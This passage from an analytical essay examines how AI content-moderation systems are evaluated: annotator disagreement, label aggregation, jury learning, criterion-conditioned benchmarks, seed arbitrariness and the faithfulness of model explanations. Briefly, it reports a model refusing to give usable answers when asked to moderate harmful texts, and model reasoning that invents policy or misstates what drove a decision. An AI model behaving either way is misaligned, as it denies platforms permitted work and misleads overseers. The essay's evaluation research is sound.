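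The sample was small, and the annotators were judging their own work. They had also all agreed that these 47 comments implied something toxic, so the analysis leaves out disagreement about whether a comment is toxic at all, which matters more for removal. Annotators' agreement on that question averaged 0.42 across the dataset's six languages, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

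Labels also depend on what annotators are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that annotators label the same thing differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether it breaks a rule. A picture can show a nipple without breaking the nudity rules, as the Brazilian breast cancer post did. A platform that uses answers to the factual question as labels for rule violations will train its classifier on the wrong judgments, however careful the annotators are.

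Even a question about harm is ambiguous if it doesn't specify whose harm counts. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, studied 637 people who rated AI-generated images for harm on a scale from 0 to 4, once for themselves and once for other people. White annotators' ratings averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black annotators' ratings averaged 1.09 and 1.23. If the instructions had asked only whether an image was harmful, some annotators would presumably have answered for themselves and some for other people, and the labels would have mixed the two.

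The annotators also left 5,372 optional comments explaining their ratings. Wang and colleagues used a language model to look for moral language in them and found it in 24.4%, although it found none in the task instructions. Comments about care for others, or about purity, which is closely tied to disgust, were associated with higher harm ratings and with slightly less agreement between annotators. This fits the idea that people disagree partly because they have different moral concerns. But the evidence is weak, because the association was small, a third of the annotators left no comments, and the language model often missed moral language. On test posts from Reddit, it found only 42% of those about care and 20% of those about purity.

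### How the choice of annotators decides the label

Suppose a post attacks a group, and 90% of the people in that group would call it hateful, compared with 30% of everyone else. If a share *g* of the annotators belongs to the group, the share who call the post hateful is

0.9*g* + 0.3(1 − *g*) = 0.3 + 0.6*g*

| Annotators from the targeted group | Call the post hateful | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
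| One in ten | 36% | Allowed |
| One in three | 50% | Tie |
| One in two | 60% | Hateful |

The label reverses even though the post and the policy are the same and nobody has changed their mind. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore decides whose judgment counts, perhaps just by hiring whoever is available. Chance also matters when there are few annotators. If a platform picks three at random from the pool in the first row, there is still a 30% chance that at least two of them will call the post hateful.

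A pool that mirrors the population isn't neutral. If the targeted group makes up 5% of the population, only 33% of a representative pool will call the post hateful, and the group will lose every vote of this kind, including those about abuse aimed at its own members. There are good reasons to give the group's members more say. They are more likely to recognise a coded insult, and they have to live with the consequences if it stays up. However, they also have an interest in the outcome. If only Catholics labelled posts about abuse by priests, some of them might call fair criticism hateful.

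Measured differences between groups are usually much smaller than the 90% against 30% in the invented example. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites earlier research in which African American and LGBTQ annotators considered online comments more toxic than a control group did. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured such differences using the same image ratings as Wang, Díaz and colleagues. When a Black and a White annotator rate the same image, the probability that the Black annotator gives the higher harm score is 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability is 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. In the invented example, it would be 0.80 with ties counted as half.

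These are averages over 1,000 images, and an average can hide a complete split on a single image. For one image whose prompt used a slur for Black people, every Black annotator labelled the result safe and every other annotator labelled it unsafe. Only a handful of Black annotators would have rated that image, but the case suggests that adding people from the targeted group doesn't always make the labels stricter.

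### Estimating the truth from conflicting labels

Majority voting counts every annotator equally. Some researchers instead estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight their labels accordingly. Skorski and Landowska (2025) did this in *Beyond Human Judgment*, using more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people on over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news article extracts. The annotators had recorded whether each text expressed moral values such as care, fairness or loyalty. This task differs from deciding on removals, but it raises the same problem of what to do when labels conflict.

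The method assumes that each text has a true category *k*. If annotator *j* gave the answer *y*ⱼ, then

Pr(true category is *k*) ∝ π(*k*) × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ)

where π(*k*) is how common the category is and θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ) is the probability that annotator *j* gives that answer when *k* is true. For example, suppose a fifth of posts are hateful. Ana recognises 90% of hateful posts, Ben and Carl recognise 40% each, and all three wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If Ana calls a post hateful and the two men don't, a majority vote makes it "allowed". The formula gives a 64% probability that it is hateful, because Ben and Carl miss so much that their silence means little.

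Skorski and Landowska compared the annotators with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, three language models that newer ones have since overtaken. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the moral values in the texts, while the annotators missed 52.7%. The models also marked moral values that weren't there somewhat more often, at 16.1% against 10.1%.

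This is decent evidence that the models detect moral language that people overlook. An independent expert also reviewed a selection of texts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and agreed with the models about most of them. But the error rates depend on correct answers that the researchers estimated from the annotations, counting the language model as one more annotator. The news extracts had an average of only 1.3 human annotations each, so a large share of the evidence for the correct answers came from the model being tested.

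The method has a more basic problem when people disagree about values. It estimates annotators' reliability from how much they tend to agree with the emerging consensus, so an annotator with consistent but unusual views will be rated unreliable and lose influence. If most annotators treat every use of a slur as abuse, one who correctly recognises friendly, reclaimed uses would appear to keep missing abuse. When people have different moral views about a text, ranking above most annotators means being closer to a weighted consensus, which may itself be wrong.

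### Software, professionals and users compared

The labels for testing a moderation system could come from the platform's moderators or its users, and the choice can change which system looks best. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compares three sets of decisions about the same comments on the news site AOL. An automated system sorted each comment when it was posted, and a professional moderator made the final decision. Later, 863 registered users decided whether each comment should stay, without seeing the other decisions. The analysis covers 8,588 user decisions on ten comments, two each for violence, doxxing (exposing private information), hate speech, sexual content and personal attacks.

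| | Left up | Agreement with users | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 66% of decisions | – | – |
| Automated system | 7 of 10 comments | 65% | 0.19 |
| Professional moderators | 5 of 10 comments | 54% | 0.09 |

Users' judgments were closer to the software's than to the professionals', but not very close to either. The software's judgments matched the professionals' on six comments and differed on four, including both hate speech comments.

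The software is correct on six comments out of ten when the professionals' decisions are used as labels. Barnoy's figures for individual comments imply that it is also correct on six when the labels come from the majority view among users, while the professionals are correct on only four. A system that removed nothing would be correct on nine by the users' labels.

Ten comments are far too few to show which kinds of post divide people, and the users were volunteers who saw each comment without the conversation around it. The automated system's decision to publish was also provisional, since a moderator would check the comment afterwards. Still, the users' reasons show that an "allowed" label can reflect different judgments. In 38% of their decisions to leave a comment up, they thought it wasn't toxic. In another 35%, they thought it was toxic but not enough to justify removing it. In those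 cases, users and professionals may have agreed about what was wrong with the comment but disagreed about how bad it had to be to justify removal.

Barnoy declines to treat any of the three as the gold standard. This is sensible because they had different tasks. The professionals had to apply the platform's rules, while the survey asked users what the site should do with each comment. The professionals' labels are therefore the better test of whether a system follows the policy, while the users' labels are more useful for finding out whether the policy suits them.

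### From the test sample to other posts

A system can match good labels in a test and still do badly when a platform deploys it, because the test posts may be unlike the posts people actually write. Tonneau and colleagues tested hate speech detectors that were publicly available in 2024. The detectors' average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, was 87.2% on sentences designed to test known difficulties, 40% on the datasets researchers usually use, and 9.4% on a random sample of one day's tweets.

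Part of this drop comes from the smaller share of hateful posts. A detector that guesses at random has an average precision of about 50% when half the posts are hateful, and about 0.7% when 0.7% of them are. But a platform has to moderate posts as they come, so the detectors' lower score is the relevant one. The detectors also confused offensive tweets with hateful ones. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets for each language or country were offensive but not hateful. The best detectors' average precision was also higher across five European languages (23.1% on average) than across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish (9.3%).

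Gemini 3.5's F1 of 0.60 on random Bluesky posts suggests that newer models do much better than these detectors. A platform still needs to test them on a random sample of live posts in every language it serves, and to repeat the test as slang and news events change. The sample has to be large because violations are rare. Even a large sample can miss systematic failures if the system matches the combined labels for the wrong reasons.

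### Keeping the disagreement

Instead of reducing annotators' labels to one, a dataset can keep them all. It can record that 36% of annotators called the post in the earlier example hateful, rather than recording the post as "allowed", and engineers can train a model to predict that percentage. A platform could then send divisive posts to a person and let software handle the rest. Keeping minority labels also helps measure a classifier's performance more accurately. One common measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that a toxicity classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once labels from outside the majority were properly counted.

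The percentage of annotators who object to a piece of content depends on who the annotators were, and it doesn't show which of them objected. A platform also has to decide whether a figure such as 36% is enough to justify removal.

Another approach is to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. Gordon and colleagues built a model that does this from 107,620 comments labelled by 17,280 people on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only annotators' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning how individuals differ from others in their group.

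Models that predict individual annotators' labels work less well for people with unusual opinions. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with everyone else. On a 100-point scale, an algorithm typically off by 20 points for an average annotator would be off by about 25 for someone one standard deviation more prone to disagree. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no clear difference. Some of the annotators who disagreed more may have been careless, and no algorithm can predict random clicking. But if many were sincere, the method works worst for the dissenters whose views it is meant to preserve.

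### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues used their model of individual annotators to make the choice of judges explicit. A moderator specifies a jury of twelve, for instance six women and six men, with three jurors from each of four ethnic groups. The system picks annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this with 100 different juries that fit the same description and uses the median result. A moderator can also ask for different jurors on different subjects, such as more women for comments about women, or find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

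Eighteen moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch tried designing a jury, and the researchers could analyse sixteen of the results. On average, the share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share of the original pool of annotators, which was 74% White. The juries also changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The changes were concentrated among divisive comments. Two random annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose outcome changed, and 37.2% of the time about the others.

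A chosen jury may entrench prejudice, and Gordon and colleagues admit that someone who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. A platform could also try several juries, keep the one that produces the decisions it already wanted and present the result as the community's judgment. Reserving seats by race or gender may encourage people to assume that everyone in a group thinks alike.

They reply that an ordinary classifier already has a jury, which nobody chose deliberately and users can't see. They want platforms to publish the makeup of their juries so that people can object to it, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side excludes jurors for an improper reason. Because the system models individuals, it can also show disagreement within each group.

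This reply is a convincing criticism of ordinary classifiers, because a known bias is easier to challenge than a hidden one. But publishing a jury's composition does little good unless someone outside the platform can force the platform to change it, and the proposal includes no standard for a fair composition. The jurors also don't deliberate. They can't hear an argument, ask what a post meant or notice that the system has predicted their votes wrongly. In the 2022 study they were rating toxicity, so their verdict doesn't establish whether a post breaks a particular policy.

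### The best case for labels

Human labels are cheap to collect. Rastogi and colleagues paid each annotator $22.50 to rate about 50 images, or about 45 cents a rating, while a careful written decision about one post can take an expert hours. Researchers can also publish labelled posts, as Tonneau and colleagues did, so that anyone can test a new system on the same posts and check any labels that look wrong. A platform's assurance that its moderation reflects its values gives outsiders nothing similar to check.

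Imperfect labels can also show that a system is very bad. Suppose every post has a correct decision, but exactly one label in ten is wrong. A system that matches 95% of the labels must decide between 85% and 95% of the posts correctly, and one that matches 60% must decide between 50% and 70% correctly. The first system is better no matter which labels are wrong. But if two systems match 91% and 89% of the labels, either could be better.

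Bluesky's own moderation system caught only 12% of the labelled violations in the test described earlier, a failure too large to blame on the labels. Most of those labels would have to be wrong for the system to have caught even half of the real violations among them. Researchers can strengthen this kind of evidence by reporting results separately for posts on which all the annotators agreed. If a system often gets those posts wrong, its developers can't easily attribute the errors to a difference in values.

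## Testing whether a system responds to the right features

A moderation system responds to the right features if it changes its decision when something relevant about a post changes, and keeps its decision when only something irrelevant does. Agreement with labels is a poor test of this when relevant and irrelevant features tend to occur together. Suppose a policy forbids threats of violence, and a system has learned to remove any post containing the word "kill":

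| Post | Correct decision | System's decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Come near my shop again and I'll kill you." | Remove | Remove |
| "See you at chess on Friday." | Leave up | Leave up |
| "Come near my shop again and I'll break your legs." | Remove | Leave up |
| "I'll kill you at chess on Friday." | Leave up | Remove |

If the test set contains only posts like the first two, the system matches every label. The first and third posts should get the same decision because both are threats, but the system treats them differently. The first and fourth both contain "kill", and the system gives them the same decision even though only the first is a threat.

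A test needs pairs of posts that differ in a relevant feature as well as pairs that differ only in an irrelevant one. With only the second kind, a system that removes everything would pass, because its decision never changes. Somebody also has to decide which features are relevant. The policy settles this for most features, but people disagree about some, such as the author's race.

### One text, three criteria

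A test can also keep the post and change the rule. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, did this with three separate criteria:

- Under the appearance criterion, a text is a violation if offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions in it are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant.
- Under the intention criterion, it is a violation if the author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, or presses others into it.
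- Under the demonstration criterion, it is a violation if the text itself gives practical guidance for causing harm, or details that someone could imitate.

The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" violates the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion, because it asks for instructions without giving any.

Existing datasets usually combine such criteria in one label, so Zhang and colleagues needed new labels. Their method, DECO, has a language model, GPT-4.1, score each text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the criteria:

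| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *f*₁ | Offensive or otherwise sensitive words |
| *f*₂ | Themes of harm |
| *f*₃ | The author's support for what the text describes |
| *f*₄ | Steps, methods or instructions |
| *f*₅ | Vivid, concrete detail |
| *f*₆ | The author's distance from it, through criticism, doubt or neutral reporting |

Fixed formulas then turn the scores into labels. A text is a violation of

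- appearance if *f*₁ > 2
- intention if *f*₂ > 3 and *f*₃ > 3 and *f*₃ − *f*₆ > 2
- demonstration if *f*₂ > 3 and either *f*₄ > 4 or *f*₅ > 4

For example, a speech praising an arson attack might score 7 for harm, 9 for support and 0 for distance, so it would violate the intention criterion. A news report quoting the speech might still score 4 for support, but it would pass because it scores 8 for distance.

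Zhang and colleagues gave four models the texts and one criterion at a time. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20,000 texts from Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments:

| Labels | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Appearance | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Intention | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Demonstration | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Gemini caught 92% of violations according to the combined labels, but only 25% of those according to the intention labels. Its accuracy on intention was still high because such violations are rare. Gemini missed three quarters of them but was wrong about only 8% of all comments, so they can make up at most about 11% of the dataset. On appearance, the models instead flagged many harmless texts. At least one model flagged a complaint that a film was "a load of shite".

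### When two criteria disagree

Accuracy on one criterion doesn't show whether a model distinguishes it from another. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each model's decisions on the same text under two criteria. They measured how often the model got both decisions right, separately for texts that have the same label under both criteria (same-label pair accuracy) and texts that have different labels (different-label pair accuracy). As in the *PolicyShiftGuard* test on images, a model that ignores the criterion scores 0 on different-label texts, while one that makes each decision by coin toss scores 0.25.

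The models did worst at separating intention from demonstration. Their different-label pair accuracy was:

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

On Civil Comments, the first three models had a same-label pair accuracy of 0.99 for these two criteria. High accuracy is easier to reach here because most comments violate neither criterion, and a model can get those right by calling them safe both times.

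Similar scores on different-label texts can also have different causes. Few comments contain instructions, so when the two labels differ, the comment usually violates only the intention criterion. Gemini's score of 0.25 therefore probably reflects the same failure as its recall of 0.25, since it called most of these comments safe under both criteria. Llama caught 62% of the intention violations but scored only 0.28, so it must often have flagged the same comments for demonstration, as it did with the question about killing a person. Llama would wrongly remove too many comments on a platform that bans instructions but allows angry talk, while Gemini would miss many violations on a platform that bans malicious intent.

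### Are DECO's labels good enough?

GPT-4.1 supplied the scores behind the labels, so its mistakes can look like mistakes by the models under test. To check the labels, five people with a background in language-processing research labelled 200 texts without seeing DECO's labels. The sample was chosen to include many texts on which the criteria conflict. The majority of the annotators agreed with DECO on 82% of the appearance labels, 84% of the intention labels and 98% of the demonstration labels.

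The annotators also agreed with DECO more often than with one another (80% versus 71% for intention). This comparison is skewed in DECO's favor because Zhang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one annotator answered "uncertain" and another didn't, but left out uncertain answers when comparing annotators with DECO.

A 16% error rate in DECO's labels would not explain Gemini's low recall on intention. For every 100 comments that DECO labelled as violations, Gemini flagged 25. If 16 of those labels were wrong and Gemini had correctly left all 16 comments unflagged, its recall would rise only to 25/84, or 0.30. About 73 of the 100 labels would have to be wrong for its recall to reach 0.92.

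However, the labels on violations may be worse than the overall figure of 84%. One comment that DECO labelled as an intention violation argues that multiculturalism doesn't work and that it might have been better if everyone had "stayed put". Zhang and colleagues call it borderline. The criterion they gave the models is whether the author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, and a model that finds only a complaint about immigration policy has arguably applied it correctly. The formula can't distinguish such a complaint from an endorsement of harm, because *f*₃ measures support for whatever the text describes, even if that isn't the harm.

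The results on ToxicChat, a set of conversations with chatbots, are the most doubtful. Gemini's accuracy on intention was 0.55, and its recall was 0.16. If most of its errors were missed violations, the formula must have found harmful intentions in at least a quarter of the conversations, which seems high. With stricter thresholds, the models' different-label scores were still between 0.04 and 0.14, but stricter thresholds don't help if the score they are applied to measures the wrong thing.

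DECO therefore gives good evidence that combined labels can hide a failure to apply particular criteria, but weaker evidence of how common that failure is. Newer models have also overtaken all four models it tested. Scoring features separately has some independent support. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) combined a model's scores for separate attributes of hate speech, using weights fitted to human judgments, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose their weights by hand. The combined score explained up to 71% of the variation in human hate speech scores and did better than asking a model for the overall score directly. However, a good fit to an overall human score can't show that the score for each attribute is right.

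### Several violations and changing rules

A post can break several rules at once, and a system may respond only to the most obvious violation. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 1,400 texts. Of these, 980 broke at least one rule, and most of the 980 broke two or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 0.79 when every label counted equally, but 0.54 when every category counted equally. The dataset has 575 labels for insults and 34 for drug abuse, so a model can score well on the first measure while doing badly on the rarer categories. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the best models in the test, found an average of 81% of the violations per text, counting only texts that had violations.

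A second test applied four sets of rules, each for a different invented setting, to the same 2,000 texts. The rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults. The rules for a live chat about computer games forbid insults about gender and some kinds of hatred and discrimination, but allow other insults. A model that follows the rules should therefore flag a crude insult in a review and leave it up in the chat.

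GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 for the reviews and 0.51 for the chat. Dong and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models react to offensive words even when the rules allow them. They may be right, but precision also falls when violations are rarer, as it did for the hate speech detectors tested on random tweets. The chat rules forbid far fewer of these texts than the review rules do, so the gap alone is not good evidence that the model ignored the change in rules. A more informative test would be to count how often the model reversed its decision on texts that one set of rules forbids and the other allows.

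Giving the models two worked examples raised the average F1 on this test from 0.58 to 0.61 across six models, so the instructions alone lacked some information the models could use. Dong and colleagues also excluded gpt-oss-120b, the parent of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, because it gave no usable answer to 58% of the texts in the first test. A model trained to avoid harmful material may refuse to moderate it.

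GMP's labels have a similar weakness to DECO's. DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o produced them, and human experts decided only when all three disagreed. The same three models were also tested against these labels, which probably gave them an advantage. If all three tend to classify insults as impermissible, the labels will have the same bias.

### Measuring the weight of each feature

A researcher can measure what influences a decision without judging whether it is right. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, did this with models that process images as well as text. He created simulated social media posts and randomly varied the slurs, the swearing, the topic, the author's race and gender, the replies and the number of likes. The models received a hate speech policy adapted from X's and chose which of two posts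 was more likely to violate it. For comparison, 1,854 people each made 15 such choices, with posts drawn from a collection of 210,000. Davidson (2025) used the same collection in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* to study how long models reason.

Varying the features of posts at random lets researchers measure the weight of each feature without correct labels, because the other features balance out. Suppose a model has to pick one post from each of 1,000 pairs in which one author is Black and the other is White. If race has no influence, the model should pick the Black author's post about 500 times, because slurs and topics are equally common in both groups. If it picks that post 560 times, race has influenced its decisions.

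The larger models considered context and closely matched human judgments. But biases related to demographics and particular words remained, especially in smaller models. Prompting could strengthen the models' sensitivity to context but not eliminate it, and some models responded particularly strongly to visual signs of the author's identity. An earlier version of the work, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that GPT-4o considered the author's race when judging racist language and reclaimed slurs, much as people did.

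This makes race a difficult feature to test. If a policy permits people to reclaim a slur used against their own group, the author's race is relevant to posts containing that slur but not to ordinary insults. An overall average can hide a model's failure to distinguish these cases. Suppose a fifth of the pairs contain reclaimed slurs, and the model picks the Black author's post in 26% of those and 56% of the others. It picks the Black author's post in 50% of all pairs and so looks unbiased, although it treats Black authors more harshly when no reclaimed slur is involved. Researchers therefore have to estimate the effect of race separately for each kind of language.

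A model can also match human judgments while using the wrong features. If people are harsher on posts by Black authors, a model that matches them perfectly will be too. And asking a model to choose the worse of two posts doesn't show whether it would remove either, so it could rank posts well and still remove far too many.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Sometimes a decision depends on something that isn't a feature of the post. Before training a classifier, engineers pick a random seed, a number that determines details such as the model's starting values. Nobody thinks the seed should affect anyone's right to speak. In an early study of this problem, *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly with different seeds. The resulting models were about equally accurate, but the decision could change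 with the seed for roughly 30% of texts.

The 30% counts texts on which the models were not unanimous, so any two of them may have disagreed on fewer. The more models researchers train, the more likely it is that at least one will dissent. If each model has a 10% chance of flagging a particular post, two models will disagree about it 18% of the time, but ten models will fail to be unanimous 65% of the time. The 30% shows how many decisions were open to chance, and a platform that retrained its model once would change fewer than that.

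Some of these texts were presumably borderline, and for those it may not matter much which permissible decision a platform makes. But the models also disagreed about texts on which the human annotators all agreed. If the annotators were right, some of the models were wrong, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show whom their errors harm. Arbitrary decisions were more common for texts about LGBTQ topics than for texts labelled as misogynistic or misandrist.

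Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin and argue that it conflicts with the requirement to justify restrictions on expression. The user can't discover the problem by examining the deployed model, because the cause is a choice made during training. Human moderation can also be arbitrary, since the outcome can depend on which reviewer gets the post, but software repeats its mistakes more consistently than people do, so the same user can lose out every time.

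Platforms can reduce the problem by training several models and following the majority, as earlier researchers proposed. They can also send posts to a person when the models disagree. Both methods need more computing power, and neither helps when all the models have learned the same bad shortcut, such as the one about the word "kill".

A platform that uses a policy-reading model still has to choose which model to use, even if it never chooses a seed. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) reports that Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave seven systems more than 1.3 million constructed sentences about 125 groups and found "substantial variation" in how the systems classified identical content. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from Mistral treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that called the group "great people", while other systems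 gave more weight to the positive message. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in accuracy, which the study doesn't rule out. Some also reflects different rules about slurs. A platform could reasonably adopt either rule, but if it picks a system for its price, it adopts one without considering it.

Human reviewers might correct arbitrary decisions, or they might defer to whatever score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tests this in college admissions by randomly assigning which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees and measuring whether the difference between the models affects the outcome. A platform could run the same experiment on posts its models disagree about. If reviewers remove more posts when they see the harsher model's score, their review is not an independent check.

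### Testing for moral competence

All of these tests tell the system which rule to apply or use features that the researchers have chosen in advance. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, think that a test of moral competence should also cover the work of finding out what matters. They object to scoring models by how well they predict human verdicts. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. They propose asking whether a model can

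- identify the morally relevant features of a situation
- weigh their importance
- explain why each one matters
- reach an overall judgment
- recognise what further information it needs

They tried this on six models from 2024 and 2025. In the first experiment, the models and members of the public answered these questions about 12 short moral scenarios from earlier research, and 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being asked for the correct verdict. No model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o's did better on four.

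The second experiment used 12 new scenarios without morally loaded language, in which the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details. Three models now did worse than people at identifying the relevant features. In a direct comparison on that task, the estimated chance that an assessor would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one fell from 53% to 41%. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions. So a test that points out the relevant features may leave out the part that models do worst.

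The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer. The new scenarios also differed from the old ones in more than their irrelevant details, since the old ones may have been in the models' training data. Moral philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment, perhaps because they have no special skill in such cases or because the assessors couldn't recognise it.

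Kilov and colleagues used scenarios about personal dilemmas and deliberately avoided legal and institutional questions, which are central to moderation. Adapting the test would mean giving a system a post as a moderator might find it, with the image, the thread, the author's earlier posts and a lot of irrelevant material. For the photograph of the man bleeding at a demonstration, a good answer would mention the caption accusing the police, the severity of the injury and whether viewers could identify the man, and would ignore the colour of his jacket. People who know the policy would have to list the relevant features of each test post beforehand, which is slow, and they would sometimes disagree.

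They would also have to decide what a system should do when a feature matters morally but the policy ignores it. If the policy bans all images of injury, a system that made its own exception for the photograph would be using the kind of discretion that the legality test is meant to prevent. It could instead apply the rule and report the conflict to the people who write the policy.

Detecting missing information is useful only if the system can act on it. The annotators who checked DECO's labels could answer "uncertain", but the models had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". A moderation system would need a third option to request the missing fact, and a person or another program would have to look it up. Researchers could then check whether the request was sensible. If the system requests confirmation that a video of a beating comes from a film, they can give it the same post twice, once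 with the answer yes and once with no. If the policy allows fictional violence and bans real violence, the two decisions should differ.

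## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its decisions

Changing a post can show which features affect a decision. A policy-reading model also gives reasons for its decision, but these explain the decision only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced it.

### Cause, reason and justification

Suppose a user comments "Someone should break that landlord's legs" under a news story about evictions. The platform removes the comment and sends a notice: "We removed your comment because it calls for violence against a person." The policy forbids such calls. A researcher then posts the same comment from test accounts and finds that the system removes it when the display name is Arabic and leaves it up when the name is English.

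The platform gave the call for violence as its reason for removing the comment. The rule and the comment's words together justify the removal well. But the author's name was also part of the cause, because the comment would have stayed up under a different name. The system presumably wouldn't remove "Lovely weather today" under either name, so the notice is correct to cite the call for violence. Still, anyone who relied on the notice would wrongly conclude that the system treats everyone's threats alike.

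A model's stated reason can also be the real cause of its decision and still fail to justify it. OpenAI warns in its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard that the model's chain of thought can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. If the model removes the comment under a rule against insulting landlords that the platform doesn't have, the explanation may be faithful and the removal still unjustified. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also separates faithfulness from correctness, so reasoning that contains factual errors can still be faithful.

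A model's stated reason sometimes supports the opposite decision. In one example from *SMARTER* (2025), a Llama model wrote that a post demeaned gay people and met the definition of hate speech, then labelled it "Normal". *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that a moderation model's reasons should apply the policy correctly and that its decision should follow from them. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores explanations of hate speech decisions on whether they state a clear conclusion, quote words that affected the decision, identify a protected group and are logically consistent. These checks are sensible, but an explanation could pass them all without mentioning the poster's name, even if the name affected the decision.

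### Longer reasoning about harder cases

The length of a chain of thought may be useful even if its content is unreliable. To test this, Davidson gave six reasoning models the same choices between simulated posts that the 1,854 people had faced in the experiment described earlier, then compared how long the people took with how many tokens each model used in its reasoning. A racist slur usually decides the choice when only one post contains it, but when both contain the same slur, people have to compare less obvious features, such as the topic or the replies.

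When the two posts were equally offensive in this way, people took 31% longer to choose. The models wrote between 51% more (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% more (Qwen 3.5 9B). The posts were similar in length, so having more to read doesn't explain why the models wrote more.

How closely people's times matched the models' reasoning depends on how many decisions are averaged together:

| Decisions averaged by | Number of groups | Correlation | Highest correlation possible, given noise in people's times |
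|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single decisions) | – | 0.15–0.19 | – |
| Slurs, topics and authors' identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

For single decisions, the length of a model's reasoning accounts for only 2–4% of the variation in how long people take. People's times also depend on things like reading speed and attention, whose effects averaging largely removes. The high correlations disappeared when Davidson grouped decisions at random, so averaging alone doesn't explain them. Even without pairs with identical slurs, the correlations were 0.72 to 0.88.

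This is good evidence that a platform could use reasoning length to find *kinds* of post that need human review. It may also help with individual posts. A model chose the same post as the person 51–63% of the time on the fifth of pairs where it reasoned most, and 75–95% of the time on the fifth where it reasoned least. Chance agreement would be 50%. But only one person judged each pair and there were no correct answers, so the disagreements don't show that the models were wrong. Davidson also didn't test judging posts one at a time, as moderators usually do.

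The length of a model's reasoning wouldn't reveal the problem with the landlord comment. The author's name can influence a model even when it decides quickly, and the platform would then have no reason to send the comment to a human reviewer.

The study also doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful, which Davidson says it could not test directly. Three raters coded 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning. When the slurs were the same, the summaries mentioned the topic more often (95% of cases, compared with 78% when the slurs differed), as well as likes and replies. In one summary, Gemini described a post's 26 likes and approving reply as "a red flag". Likes seem irrelevant to whether a post breaks a hate speech rule, though they may affect how much harm it does. If Gemini relied on them, it probably misapplied the policy, and if it didn't, the summary is misleading.

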